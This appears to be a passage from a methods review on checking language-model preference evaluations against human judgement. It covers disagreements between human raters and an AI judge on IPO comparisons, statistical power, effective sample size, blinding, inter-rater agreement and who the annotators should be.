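People and the AI judge favoured the same arm in only three of the six comparisons. People were evenly split in one, and they favoured the opposite arm from the judge in the two IPO comparisons, as noted earlier. The judge gave the IPO probe arm 34.4% wins and 44.8% losses against gold labels.

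Sampling error is unlikely to explain these two reversals. The net leads differ by 68 and 52 points, each more than 2.5 standard errors even with the smallest samples that fit the percentages. People and the judge may have seen different kinds of prompts, or they may have valued different things in IPO's answers. If people were right, the AI judge underrated this IPO model, which would weaken the earlier inference that training had damaged it. To help settle this, researchers could have the AI judge compare the same pairs that people saw, then read the answers on which people and the judge disagreed.

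### What a usable human check needs

A small human evaluation should concentrate on one or two comparisons. If 25% of judgements are ties, 250 independent judgements of one comparison give an 80% chance of detecting a net difference of about 15 percentage points. If the 250 judgements are split equally among six comparisons, the difference in any one of them must be about 37 points to have the same chance of being detected.

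The number of people matters too, because judgements by one person share that person's tastes. If each of $k$ people makes $m$ judgements, and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, 250 judgements by four people are worth about 61 independent ones. If 50 people make five judgements each, they are worth about 208.

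Annotators should not know which arm an answer came from, and the order of the two answers should be random. Galatolo and Beloucif anonymised the answers but don't mention the order. Formatting errors can identify a model even when the answers are anonymised. Lee and colleagues removed stray symbols from the ends of their tuned models' summaries before showing them to raters.

Several people should judge at least some of the same pairs so that researchers can measure agreement. Lee and colleagues had three raters for each item. In the human check by Awuni and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 66.5% of 400 pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Researchers should report both raw and chance-corrected agreement because the two can differ widely. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, all three raters agreed 81% of the time, but a chance-corrected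 measure was only 0.28 because the ratings were heavily skewed. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also included deliberately flawed answers as attention checks and replaced the work of annotators who repeatedly missed them.

Finally, the annotators should come from the population the model is meant to serve. Four people on a Swedish campus can notice broken text and judge general helpfulness, but they can't tell us whether a model has learned the preferences of young people in Africa, the group in the PRISM experiment. Galatolo and Beloucif explain that they had no access to the communities behind that dataset. A practitioner who has collected 500 seed labels from a community does have access, and could ask other members to judge the final answers.
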